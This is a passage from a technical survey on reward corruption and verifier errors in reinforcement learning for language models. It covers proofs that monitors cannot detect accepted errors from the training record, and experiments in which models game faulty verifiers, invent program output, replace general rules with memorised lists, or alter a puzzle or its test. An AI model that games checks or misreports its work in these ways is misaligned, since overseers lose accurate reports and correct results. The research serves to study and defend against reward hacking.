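| True reward if states 1 and 9 are corrupt | 1.0 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The agent that maximises observed reward stays in state 10. If states 1 and 10 are corrupt, it earns 0.1 per step when it could earn 1.0 in state 1, a regret of 0.9.

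The Bayesian agent stays in whichever state has the highest expected true reward given its prior. If its prior treats perfect scores as suspect, it may choose state 9, which is worth only 0.1 if states 1 and 9 are corrupt. If its prior treats all high scores as suspect, it might choose state 1, which is worth 0.1 if no state is corrupt. For any state it chooses, some environment in the class makes that state the worst, and further visits only repeat the same observations.

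The proof requires a prior under which, in at least one environment, a single state has a strictly higher expected true reward than all the others once the agent has seen every state. Some highly uniform priors fail this condition because they leave a tie for the highest, but Everitt and colleagues note that almost all priors satisfy it.

The theorem is about the worst case. If environments were drawn from the agent's prior, the Bayesian agent would by definition earn the highest possible average true reward. A designer with good reason to think that states 1 and 9 are uncorrupted can accept the small risk of a terrible result if they are not. The loss also depends on the agent settling on one state. Moving at random among the ten states would earn at least 0.55 per step on average in any environment of the class. Quantilising agents develop this idea by choosing at random among highly rewarded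 options.

With 1,000 risky states, two corrupt ones make up 0.2% of the total, but the regret rises to 0.999 per step. False labels in supervised learning do less damage. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) shows that choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels keeps the excess error in proportion to the average noise rate, even if the chance of a false label depends on the example. The reward learner can do worse because, unlike a classifier, it can choose which cases it encounters and spend all its time in one corrupt state.

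Everitt and colleagues argue that some false rewards are undetectable because the learner observes a state's reward only while it is in that state. It cannot check that reward against what it observes in other states unless it has decoupled feedback, meaning information about one state's reward that it receives in another.

### Correct responses and accepted errors

A fixed test suite puts a language model in a similar position, with responses in place of states. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse a verifier whose verdict on each response never changes. They assume that it accepts every correct response. The accepted responses then consist of correct ones, which the policy produces with probability p_G, and accepted errors, which it produces with probability p_H. The expected reward is

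p = p_G + p_H.

In the running example, the coding model has p_G = 0.38 and p_H = 0.02, so its expected reward is 0.40. A model with these two values swapped would almost never solve the task but would have the same expected reward.

A correctness rule states which responses are correct. It is compatible with the verifier if the verifier accepts every response that is correct under the rule. A compatible rule can label each accepted response correct or incorrect, so for 20 different accepted programs there are 2²⁰ (about a million) compatible rules, including one under which all 20 are correct.

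Moya and colleagues then ask what a monitor could learn from the complete training record. The record contains all the prompts, responses and verdicts, the policy's parameters and probabilities at every step, the gradients, and anything computable from these. It also includes further queries to the verifier. It excludes only information about correctness from other sources, so better record-keeping would not remove the limits they prove.

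The first limit is that a monitor cannot tell from the training record whether the verifier has accepted any wrong responses. Suppose two training runs use the same random choices, but every accepted response is correct in one run and some are wrong in the other. Both runs start from the same policy, so they draw the same prompt and produce the same response. The verifier gives the same verdict, which leads to the same update, and this repeats at every later step. The two records are therefore identical, and any alarm based on them gives the same result for both runs. A monitor that raises the alarm in 90% of runs with accepted errors must also raise it in 90% of the corresponding runs without them.

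A monitor also cannot reliably identify which responses are wrong, even if it knows that some are. For any correctness rule, there is another that swaps the correct responses with the accepted errors. In the running example, correct accepted programs make up 38% of responses under one rule and 2% under the other. Both rules produce the same record, and some accepted programs are wrong under each. Any verdict on a particular accepted program is right under one rule and wrong under the other, so the monitor errs with probability at least one half under at least one of them.

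Even if a controller need not identify every error, the record alone cannot guarantee selective control. Moya and colleagues define this as reducing p_H (accepted errors) whenever it is above zero, without reducing p_G (accepted correct responses). The controller may adjust each training update in any way that depends on the record. Exchanging the two groups again shows why there is no guarantee. One rule requires the first group to become rarer and the second not to, while the other rule requires the reverse. The record is the same under both rules, so the controller makes the same update, which cannot satisfy both. It can lower p_H by making all accepted responses rarer, but this also lowers p_G.

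These limits would remain even if a monitor knew the exact number of errors. Suppose it knows that exactly one of the 20 accepted programs is wrong. It could label all 20 correct and be right about 19, but it would miss the error. Because any of the 20 might be the wrong one, a controller would have to make them all less likely, which would also reduce the total probability of the 19 correct programs.

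The usual KL penalty does not separate accepted errors from correct programs either, because it depends only on the current and starting policies and is therefore the same under both correctness rules. It limits how far the probability of accepted errors can move, whether up or down. If training has already made a correct program more likely relative to an accepted error, the penalty can undo that improvement by pulling the policy back towards its starting point.

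The three limits still hold if we drop the assumption that the verifier accepts every correct response, because doing so adds compatible rules and removes none.

### What prior knowledge can rule out

Most of the million rules for the 20 programs are absurd. Under many of them, one program is correct and another that differs only in a variable name is wrong. Anyone who understands the task would reject such rules, but the impossibility proofs hold only if these rules, or others like them, remain possible. Moya and colleagues accept this. Their limits rule out a guarantee that covers every compatible rule, but a monitor may still work on a particular task, and the argument fails if we know enough to exclude one of the two exchanged rules.

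Critics raise the same objection to older no-free-lunch theorems, one of which states that every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples across all possible yes-or-no labellings. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, point out that nearly all of those labellings are patternless. At most about one in a million can be compressed by 21 bits or more. But the researchers used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real data sets well below their original size. A learner that prefers simple patterns can therefore do well on many real problems.

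A preference for simplicity helps less with corrupted rewards, because the mirror-image environment is almost as simple as the original, requiring only two extra subtractions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show a similar result for a related problem, inferring what people want from what they do. Someone who always picks tea over coffee may like tea and choose well, or like coffee and consistently choose the worse option. The second explanation reverses both the preference and the way of choosing, which adds very little to its length. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires further assumptions that observation alone cannot supply.

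Assuming that most rewards are true is also not enough, because this already holds in the ten-state example, where at least eight are true. The learner needs to know something about where the false rewards are.

A basic fact about the task is sometimes enough to identify a false reward. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained models with a mathematics verifier that accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. Asked how many ways there are to arrange seven books, one model worked out a wrong total and put a minus sign in front of it. The reward alone is consistent with this answer being correct, but a number of arrangements cannot be negative.

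Knowing which details should not affect an answer can also help detect false rewards. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and asked for a general rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The verifier checked only whether the output gave the right labels for the trains shown, so it also accepted a bare list of the eastbound trains. They then renamed the trains and cars and checked the same output again. A general rule still passes this second check, but a list fails because it uses the old names.

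This check found lists in the outputs of GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, which were trained with RLVR, but none in those of GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, which were not. Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of one model that differed only in the verifier. With the original verifier, a gap opened between the scores before and after renaming and kept growing. With the renaming check as the reward, the gap stayed near zero. The experiments cover only train puzzles, and other tasks may not have such a convenient test.

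Wang and colleagues use the faulty verifier to detect the errors it accepts, which may seem to contradict the first limit. They cut a model's written reasoning short at several points, make the model answer immediately, and record how often the verifier accepts the answer. A model scores high if it earns the reward after only a small part of its reasoning, and they treat a score above the starting model's average as a sign of cheating.

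In one experiment, the correct answer to each mathematics problem was disguised as the problem's identification number. The detection method reached an F1 score of nearly 1. F1 combines the share of cheating that a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. A language model that read the full reasoning scored about 0.7. On a coding version of the experiment, the detection method scored about 0.6 and the language model scored below 0.1.

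The method depends on cheating taking less reasoning than solving the problem, and on the starting model not cheating. Neither assumption can be confirmed from the training record. A model that had learned a faster honest method could produce the same scores as one that cheats, in which case the monitor would raise a false alarm, as the detection limit implies.

Knowing that a few accepted programs are correct is not enough to tell what share of the rest is correct. A survey, *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), explains the same problem for data in which only some positive examples have a label. If few examples have one, positives may be rare, or annotators may have labelled few of them. An added assumption can settle the question, for example that correct and incorrect programs never look alike.

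Several verdicts on the same response can help if their errors are independent. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) shows that with C possible labels, 2C − 1 noisy labels per example are enough to determine the clean-label probabilities in its statistical model. With two labels, "correct" and "incorrect", that means three verdicts per response. Running one fixed test suite three times does not give three independent verdicts. Even with three independent verifiers, we need to know that they are right more often than wrong, since otherwise the two labels could be swapped.

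A language model that reads the responses can catch many errors that a test suite misses, because it has knowledge of the task from its own training. But the suite and the model together form another fixed verifier, so the three limits apply again to any wrong program that both accept. An audit reveals whether a chosen response is correct, which is information that neither the suite nor the model provides. Auditing one of the 20 accepted programs halves the number of compatible rules, from about a million to about 524,000. The other 19 programs remain as uncertain as before unless the designer also knows how the correctness of one program is related to that of another.

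## When the learner's policy sets the corruption rate

Training a coding model against a fixed test suite does not change which wrong programs the suite accepts, but it does change how often the model writes them. Let ε(π) be the probability that a response drawn from the policy π gets a false reward. For a single prompt,

ε(π) = Σ π(y) × e(y),

where the sum runs over all responses y, and e(y) is 1 if the observed reward of y differs from its true reward and 0 otherwise. With several prompts, ε(π) is the average over them. The verifier and the task fix e(y), while π(y) changes with every update. In the running example, ε(π) starts at 2%. A model that had learned to write nothing but accepted errors would have ε(π) = 100% against the same suite.

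Random errors cannot make the corruption rate rise like this. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines random noise as errors that depend only on whether the response is correct, so the verifier's two error rates stay constant during training. If the verifier accepts 10% of wrong responses and rejects 20% of correct ones, ε(π) lies between 10% and 20% for every policy. Systematic errors depend on the response itself, so their rates can change as the policy learns. In one of the paper's experiments, the verifier accepted answers that were only close to the correct one, and its false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50.

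The corruption rate can also fall. When Egashira and colleagues used a verifier that rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese, and the rate of wrong rejections dropped from near 1. Reward draws a policy towards false acceptances and away from false rejections, so the two kinds of error do unequal harm. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports that verifiers overestimating quality did about 2.3 times as much damage as those underestimating it, for the same amount of ranking error reaching the gradient.

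### How a small difference in reward adds up

Suppose the coding model's reward includes a deduction for slow programs. For simplicity, assume every correct program earns 0.9. Incorrect programs that are accepted skip part of the work, so they run faster and earn 1. Rejected programs earn 0.

If training maximises expected reward minus the penalty β·KL(π ‖ π₀), the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(b × reward), where b = 1/β, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A larger b means a weaker penalty. The odds of an accepted error against a correct program start at 2 to 38, or 1 to 19, and become

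(1/19) × exp(0.1b).

They pass even odds when b = 10 × ln 19, which is about 29.

| b | Correct programs | Accepted errors, ε(π) | Average observed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 2% | 0.36 |
| 5 | 90.6% | 7.9% | 0.89 |
| 10 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 0.91 |
| 20 | 72% | 28% | 0.93 |
| 29.4 | 50% | 50% | 0.95 |
| 50 | 11.3% | 88.7% | 0.99 |

At first, reweighting mostly replaces rejected programs with correct ones, and the share of correct programs peaks at about 91% when b is near 6. After that, hardly any rejected programs remain, so reweighting can raise the observed reward further only by replacing correct programs with accepted errors.

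If correct programs and accepted errors earn the same reward, the odds stay at 1 to 19 for every b. Li and colleagues describe training in this case as a filter that removes rejected responses and keeps the starting policy's mix of accepted ones. In the running example, ε(π) then rises from 2% to at most 5%.

A filter can raise ε(π) much further when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the suite accepts 80% of the programs for an easy task, all of them correct, and 10% of the programs for a hard task, half of them wrong. At first, ε(π) is 2.5%. Once the filter has removed every rejected program, half the programs for the hard task are wrong but accepted, and ε(π) is 25%, although the mix of accepted programs has not changed on either task. Li and colleagues found a smaller drift of this kind in their environment, where pure filtering raised the share of errors among accepted responses, pooled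 over prompts, by about 6 percentage points.

### When the share of accepted errors grows

Actual training takes many small gradient steps on parameters that all responses share, so a step that makes one accepted response more likely also changes the probabilities of others. Moya and colleagues study an idealised version called gradient flow, with infinitely small steps and no sampling noise. Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts a response and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. They assume the verifier never rejects a correct response, so a response is correct with probability p(1 − q), and the corruption rate is ε(π) = pq.

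Their Proposition 3.1 states when reward hacking occurs, meaning that reward is higher and correctness lower at some later time than at an earlier one. This happens exactly when, at some moment in training,

p × (growth rate of q) > (1 − q) × (growth rate of p).

The right-hand side is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more responses, and the left-hand side is the correctness lost because a larger share of the accepted responses is wrong. At the start of the running example, p is 0.40 and q is 5%, so correctness falls only if q rises by more than 2.4 percentage points for each point of acceptance gained. At p = 0.98 and q = 30%, a rise of just over 0.7 points for each point of acceptance is enough to lower correctness.

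Proposition 3.2 gives the condition for q to grow. Let G be the correct responses, H the accepted errors and N the rejected responses. For each group, let s be the gradient of the logarithm of its total probability, which is the direction in parameter space that raises this logarithm fastest. The share q grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The first term, the correctness-to-hack leakage, is positive if the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct responses. It is negative if those changes favour correct responses over accepted errors. The second term, the hack bias, arises because accepted errors contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of accepted responses. It is never negative, and it grows with q if the gradients stay the same.

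Whether the share of errors grows depends heavily on the leakage. Suppose the policy can write only one program of each kind and has a separate parameter for each. The leakage is then −1 and the hack bias is 2q, so the share of errors grows only if errors already make up more than half of accepted responses. At q = 5%, the correct program is more common, so its share grows instead.

Now suppose training adjusts a single parameter that controls how closely programs fit the visible tests. Let the rejected program score 0 on this feature, the correct one 1, and the accepted error 1.2, because its code only fits those tests. The leakage is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and the hack bias is 0.05 × 0.2² = 0.002. The share of errors now grows from the start, even though both accepted programs earn the same reward. By the time the suite accepts 99% of programs, q has risen from 5% to about 12%. Growth then slows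 because the gradient shrinks as rejected programs disappear.

Moya and colleagues simulated a policy with fixed features, varying the starting share of errors, q. When q started at 10%, correctness and reward both improved. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. A growing share of errors strengthens the hack bias, which can produce a feedback loop. But the condition describes only the current policy and may stop holding as the gradients change.

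Sharing parameters across prompts can also suppress errors. Li and colleagues show that training on prompts where the verifier accepts a wrong answer raises that answer's probability across all prompts, while training on prompts where the verifier rejects it lowers that probability. Two verifiers with the same false-positive rate can therefore have opposite effects on ε(π).

These results do not yet provide a theory of GRPO, which estimates gradients from small groups of responses and divides by the standard deviation of their rewards. Gupta and Joshi found no theory of exploitable errors for such group-relative updates and call its absence the largest gap in the field.

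### Testing the classical assumptions

A guarantee for a fixed corruption rate applies only if that rate stays valid as the policy changes. Under Huber contamination, corruption can shift a pass rate undetectably by up to ε/(1 − ε). This limit is 2 percentage points at the initial corruption rate of 2%, but 39 points at the 28% rate that the reweighted model reaches when b is 20. At 50%, any true pass rate is consistent with the data. A developer who measured the suite's errors only on the starting model's programs would have calculated a limit of 2 points.

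A fixed test suite already violates the Massart model's cap of one half on flip probabilities. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) surveys weaker conditions, including Tsybakov noise, which lets flip probabilities come arbitrarily close to one half if inputs with such high rates are rare. Rarity is measured under a fixed distribution of inputs, but a policy can make a rare response common.

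Learning under class-conditional noise, in which correct and wrong responses have different error rates, requires only that the Youden index J be above zero. In the reweighting example, J changes as the policy does. The suite accepts 3.2% of wrong programs at the start but 83% at b = 5, because training has removed most of the wrong programs the suite can catch. J drops from 0.97 to 0.17 while the share of correct programs rises from 38% to 91%. Diochnos describes a related problem in learners that label new data with their own earlier rule. Where that rule is biased, more than half the labels can be wrong.

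Many noise models also assume that chance decides which examples the adversary can corrupt, regardless of reward. *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (2025) explains that this is true even of Massart noise, which is equivalent to an adversary that controls a share η of the labels, picked independently at random. Diochnos contrasts this kind of noise, which has no budget, with poisoning, in which the adversary picks its targets but has a budget. An exploitable error combines the harder feature of each, because the policy learns which responses earn false rewards and no budget limits how often it returns to them.

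Even without training, selecting responses by their reward can concentrate the errors. Suppose each program drawn from the starting model has a 2% chance of being an accepted error, and accepted errors earn a reward of 1 while correct programs earn 0.9. If a developer draws n programs and keeps the one with the highest reward, it will be an accepted error whenever the draw contains at least one, which has probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. With 35 programs, that probability is 51%.

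Some methods rely on most answers to each query being correct. *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) gives a typical guarantee. If every answer, including repeated answers to the same question, is wrong independently with probability at most ν < 1/2, a learner can ask each of L questions r times and take the majority. All the majorities are correct with probability at least 1 − δ if r is odd and at least

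2 ln(L/δ) / (1 − 2ν)².

For 1,000 questions with ν at 10% and δ at 5%, 31 repetitions per question are enough. Repetition does not help with a fixed test suite because its errors stay the same each time, which *Optimal Decision Tree and Adaptive Submodular Ranking with Noisy Outcomes* (2023) calls persistent noise.

Comparing different programs for the same task does not restore a clean majority either, because the policy determines which programs are common. In the reweighting example, 92% of accepted programs are correct at b = 5, but only 11% at b = 50. Some training methods use the policy's most common answer as the label. Gupta and Joshi describe one such run in which reward accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising.

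Corruption budgets are useful when the total corruption C grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Suppose a fixed error inflates one action's reward by 0.5, and the learner plays that action in all 10,000 rounds. Then C = 0.5 × 10,000 = 5,000. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret cannot exceed 10,000, so a bound of order C guarantees little. With d = 100 features, the linear-bandit bound of order dC guarantees nothing, since dC is 500,000.

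Suppose the inflated action truly earns 0.4 and another, untampered action earns 0.8. The learner observes 0.9 and 0.8, keeps playing the inflated action, and loses 4,000 in total, which is within a bound of 5,000. A learner that always plays the action with the highest observed average would satisfy this bound without any defence, because inflating a reward by 0.5 can make an action look best only if its true reward is within 0.5 of the best action's.

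For C to grow more slowly than time, ε(π) must fall towards zero, so the policy has to make accepted errors less and less often. Ordinary training tends to make these errors rarer if correct responses earn more observed reward than the errors do, and more common if the errors earn more. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, studied a constant share of corrupted episodes because, they argue, attacks in practice often grow in proportion to time.

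The remaining assumption, that all clean data come from one distribution, is easier to relax. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic, 2025) covers environments whose rewards and transitions depend on the policy in use, as when a recommender system changes its users' tastes. The learner repeatedly collects data, retrains and deploys the new policy, and an adversary corrupts a share ε of the data each time. Pollatos et al. assume that small changes in the policy have limited effects on the environment and that the data cover every state and action.

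Under these conditions, retraining converges to an approximately stable policy, one that is nearly optimal for the environment it creates, with error proportional to √ε. The guarantee holds even though the policy influences the clean data, because ε stays fixed. It would not cover a policy that raised ε with each round of retraining.

### What worst-case models still cover

The strongest classical models cover more of these cases than the word "adversary" suggests. Their guarantees hold against every strategy an adversary could use, including copying the verdicts of a faulty test suite. The guarantees therefore also cover the suite's errors, even though nobody intended them, and fail only when the policy produces more errors than the model permits.

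The guarantee in Zhang and colleagues' model covers an adversary that knows the environment and the algorithm, sees each action, and may replace the reward and the next state, but only in a share ε of the learner's episodes. If the corruption rate ε(π) stays below a known limit for every policy the learner visits during training, the share of false rewards will exceed that limit only by chance, even if the policy has learned exactly where the errors are.

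When the corruption rate is ε, no algorithm can guarantee a policy whose value is within ε/(2(1 − γ)) of the best, where γ is the discount factor. Average rewards lie between 0 and 1, so this gap is ε/2 of the highest possible value, or 1% when ε is 2%. Zhang and colleagues prove that natural policy gradient, a standard training method, comes within order √ε of the best policy if the false rewards are bounded. A version that filters out suspicious data comes within order ε^(1/4) even if they are unbounded. Both results assume that the value of each action is linear in known features. Ignoring constants, the √ε bound is 0.14 when ε is 2% and 0.71 when ε is 50%.

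When the data come from a single frozen policy, Blanc and Valiant's equivalence theorem also suggests that the amount of corruption is the main concern, because subsampling removes most of the advantage an adversary gets from seeing the sample.

Some classical guarantees fail even when ε(π) is low, because the weaker noise models also restrict where errors can occur. If the false rewards are concentrated in one kind of task, the higher error limits for nasty noise apply instead of those for malicious noise.

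The limit on ε(π) must also hold for the policies that training produces, so measuring a 2% corruption rate on the starting policy does not establish it. A developer could restrict how far the policy moves from the starting one, or measure the rate again during training with a more reliable check.

A learner may also do less damage than the adversary in these theorems, because it may never find the error. If the starting policy produces a trigger once in 10 million responses and that rate doesn't change, a run of 1 million responses has about a 10% chance of containing the trigger. Even if the learner finds the error, it may not learn to exploit it. Egashira and colleagues found that rare triggers became rarer during training when they tended to accompany wrong answers, because the rewards for correct responses favoured other behaviour.

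This protection depends on the policy as well as the verifier. Gupta and Joshi note that a policy too weak to produce a trigger cannot exploit it, so a verifier that works well for one model may fail when a more capable model trains against it.

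## Experiments on random and exploitable reward errors

Experimenters can measure how false rewards affect a policy by training it on a faulty check and scoring it with a more accurate one not used in training. When several groups did this in 2026, some policies lost hardly any accuracy even though a fifth of the verdicts were false, while others lost nearly all of it because of one faulty rule.

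### Flipping verdicts at random

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, used GRPO to train the language model Qwen3 8B on 374 programming problems from MBPP, with another 90 for validation. Each problem has three unit tests, and the reward is the share of tests that a program passes. The results for a group of programs form a grid, with a row for each program and a column for each test. The researchers flipped results with probability p in four ways: each entry separately, whole rows, whole columns, or the entire grid. They drew new flips every time a problem came up, and scored the trained models with the true test results.

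The whole-grid version had the most runs, with three to six per noise rate. With clean rewards, the validation score late in training averaged 0.890. Noise rates up to 20% changed this average by less than 1 point, and a rate of 30% lowered it by about 2 points. These averages are uncertain, since the 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 40% noise, the score dropped substantially.

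The theory of random flips predicts a pattern like this. Noise at rate p multiplies the data needed for learning by 1/(1 − 2p)², which is about 3 at 20% noise, 6 at 30% and 25 at 40%. A fixed training budget may cover a threefold increase but not a 25-fold one.

Flipping the whole grid is also an unusually mild kind of noise, because turning each reward r into 1 − r reverses every advantage A in the group without changing its size. If this happens with probability p, the average update is (1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A, which still points the right way when p is below one half. This calculation omits a penalty for badly formatted answers, which the researchers never flipped, and clipping, which limits how far one update can change a response's probability.

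Separate flips did more damage. At 10% noise, the best validation score was 0.854 with flipped entries and 0.864 with flipped rows, compared with about 0.89 for flipped columns or grids and 0.900 for clean rewards. Most of these settings had only one or two runs, but the difference has a plausible explanation. If all 8 programs in a group are correct, they get equal rewards whether the verdicts are clean or all reversed, so the model learns nothing from the group. If each program's verdict instead flips separately with probability 10%, there is a 57% chance that at least one does. If only one flips, that program gets an advantage of −2.65, although it is as good as the other seven. Such false comparisons cancel on average, but they make individual updates noisier.

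### The switch at J = 0

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived a prediction for verifiers whose two error rates differ. They treat the policy as a mixture of correct and wrong solutions and follow the probability w of a wrong one under GRPO. If the verifier's errors depend only on whether a solution is correct, w changes at the rate

−c × (J/s) × w²(1 − w)²,

where c is the learning rate, s is the standard deviation of the observed rewards, and J is the Youden index. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction of learning. Wrong solutions die out if J is above zero and take over if it is below zero, and at exactly zero there is no systematic change. In this model, any positive J eventually leads to the same accuracy as clean rewards, and noise affects only how long that takes.

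Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems with artificially flipped verdicts. Validation accuracy rose during training when J was positive and fell when it was negative. But training lasted only two passes through the data, while the theory assumes unlimited training time. Gupta and Joshi report that at J = 0.3 the model scored 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. J alone therefore does not determine how much accuracy a limited run loses.

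The survey by Gupta and Joshi also contains results that the theory does not explain. Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, close to the 75.9% it reached with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped only 30%, although J is 0.4 in that case and the theory predicts only slower learning. In experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues, independent flips lowered performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. They trained without clipping, and restoring it in a short test recovered about 6 points.

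The KL penalty in that set-up can also lower final accuracy. Suppose 38% of a model's programs are correct before training, and the penalty has strength b = 5 in the notation of the reweighting example. With a perfect verifier, the best policy multiplies the odds of a correct program by e⁵ and reaches 98.9% accuracy. Random errors with J = 0.4 reduce the average reward difference between correct and wrong programs from 1 to 0.4. The best policy then multiplies the odds by only e², and accuracy stops at 81.9% however long training continues.

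A model can improve even at J = 0. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on the same mathematics benchmark from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. Other model families gained little or got worse, and Qwen's improvement largely vanished on a more recent set of problems. Researchers disagree about the cause. Clipping may strengthen habits the model already has, or the model may have seen the benchmark before. Gupta and Joshi count 46 studies that train a policy, and 44 of them use a Qwen model, so peculiarities of that family could affect much of the evidence.

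### Errors with a trigger

The random-error studies fix the error rates in advance. Egashira and colleagues compared such errors with ones that a policy can learn to cause. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which an exact checker is easy to write, and then added one fault at a time to the checker. The training method was a variant of GRPO, and each run lasted 500 steps. Both models began at about 20% accuracy. On new problems, their accuracy after training was as follows:

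| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

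The two trigger words had different effects because each led to different behaviour in the rest of the response. A model rewarded for "Certainly" opened with the word and usually then worked out the sum. Once nearly every response earned the full reward, the model had nothing left to learn from, so accuracy stopped rising. A model rewarded for "python" wrote code that it could not run and invented its output.

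To find out what separates these cases, the researchers trained about 60 more models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. They measured how often the starting model used the phrase and its conditional advantage, which is the average advantage of responses containing the phrase when an exact checker supplies the rewards. A negative value means that these responses are worse than others to the same problem. Four of the phrases illustrate the pattern:

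| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Product | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | −0.017 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | −0.008 | 0.89 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | +0.011 | 0.72 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | +0.033 | 0.68 |

Common phrases that tended to appear in bad answers caused collapse. Rare phrases that tended to appear in bad answers became even rarer as the model trained on correct answers, and the model learned almost normally. Phrases that tended to appear in good answers became more common as those answers did, and accuracy levelled off too early.

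Gupta and Joshi reduce this to a rule that the loss of accuracy follows conditional advantage multiplied by initial frequency. Egashira and colleagues discuss both factors but never multiply them, and the results for the four phrases do not fit the rule. The phrase with the largest positive product did worse than "let me verify", whose product is negative, and collapse occurred with the phrase whose product was most negative.

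When the checker accepted the word "python" only half the time, the models did not exploit the fault and learned almost as well as with a correct checker. The word's initial frequency and conditional advantage don't explain this, because the frequency was the same as before and so was the advantage, which depends only on true rewards. Comparing average rewards fits the result better. A wrong answer with the trigger earns 0.5 on average, and honest answers earn more once the model gets most sums right. When the trigger worked 80% of the time, Qwen's accuracy fell at first and began to recover after about 100 steps, as one would expect if honest answers took longer to earn more than the trigger.

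A lower initial error rate did not guarantee a better result. When the researchers removed half the range of near-correct answers that the checker accepted, leaving errors on only one side, final accuracy was worse, especially for OLMo. The effect of a fault also depends on the starting model. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the fault tied to that word did not affect its learning.

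### Faults that came with the verifier

The researchers planted these faults, whereas Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied faults in a test suite that developers already use. In the main experiment, Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 MBPP tasks, using either the original tests (about 3 per task) or a later set (about 105 per task), with five runs of 400 steps for each set. Zhang preregistered the main comparisons, publicly committing to the hypotheses and analysis before the data existed.

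The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but did little harm to what the model learned. On new tasks, scored with the larger test set, the model trained on the original tests finished 0.20 points behind (upper 95% confidence limit, 0.75 points). The share of rewards going to programs that the larger set rejects did not grow during training, and in one of two further model families it declined. It also did not grow when training was extended to twice as many steps.

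Zhang checked 2,821 programs that had earned a reward but failed the extra tests in the larger test set. About 48% were actually wrong, so the failures were not all false alarms. The models already wrote the same wrong programs before training, so training appears to have rewarded existing mistakes without teaching the models to seek out new ones. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and Zhang makes no claim about larger ones.

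A model trained for longer can find a fault in the verifier that it would miss in a shorter run. In the train-puzzle experiment by Helff and colleagues, the scores before and after renaming stayed close until about step 250, but differed by about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale by step 500. The model's reward from the faulty verifier kept rising, while its ability to find general rules levelled off. There is similar evidence from a released model, Olmo 3.1 32B, which used the shortcut on 13 of 1,000 puzzles. Olmo 3 32B, which had less reinforcement learning, never used it.

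The shortcut was also more common on puzzles that were hard to solve honestly. Across all the models that Helff and colleagues tested, 458 of 498 shortcuts came from the harder half of the puzzles. GPT-5-mini's shortcuts increased with reasoning effort, from none at low effort to 32 at medium effort and more than 80 at high effort.

Judge models also introduce reward errors. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the MBPP tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass, the validation score peaked at 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and later fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Each judge was used in only one run, and the judges differ in more than size, so the comparison does not identify the cause of the difference. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi collected, training against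 a pass-or-fail judge collapsed in 5 of 10 runs, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

### Changing the check

Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models on their number puzzle with reinforcement learning alone, and only two learned to cheat by altering the puzzle or its test. They then took models that had not cheated and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions from o4-mini, 1.2% of which contained cheating. After further reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B cheated in 96% of test cases and largely lost the ability to solve the puzzles honestly. Llama-3.1-8B almost never cheated, although it was fine-tuned on the same examples.

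They also fine-tuned three smaller models on sets of exactly 2,000 solutions to separate the share of bad examples from their number. Models adopted cheating more slowly after fine-tuning on a set with 5% cheating than on sets with 10% or 20%. Qwen2.5-3B also ended up cheating less with the 5% set, at about 19% compared with roughly half. This agrees with the trigger experiments, where initial frequency was important, because fine-tuning makes the policy more likely to try cheating before reinforcement learning begins.

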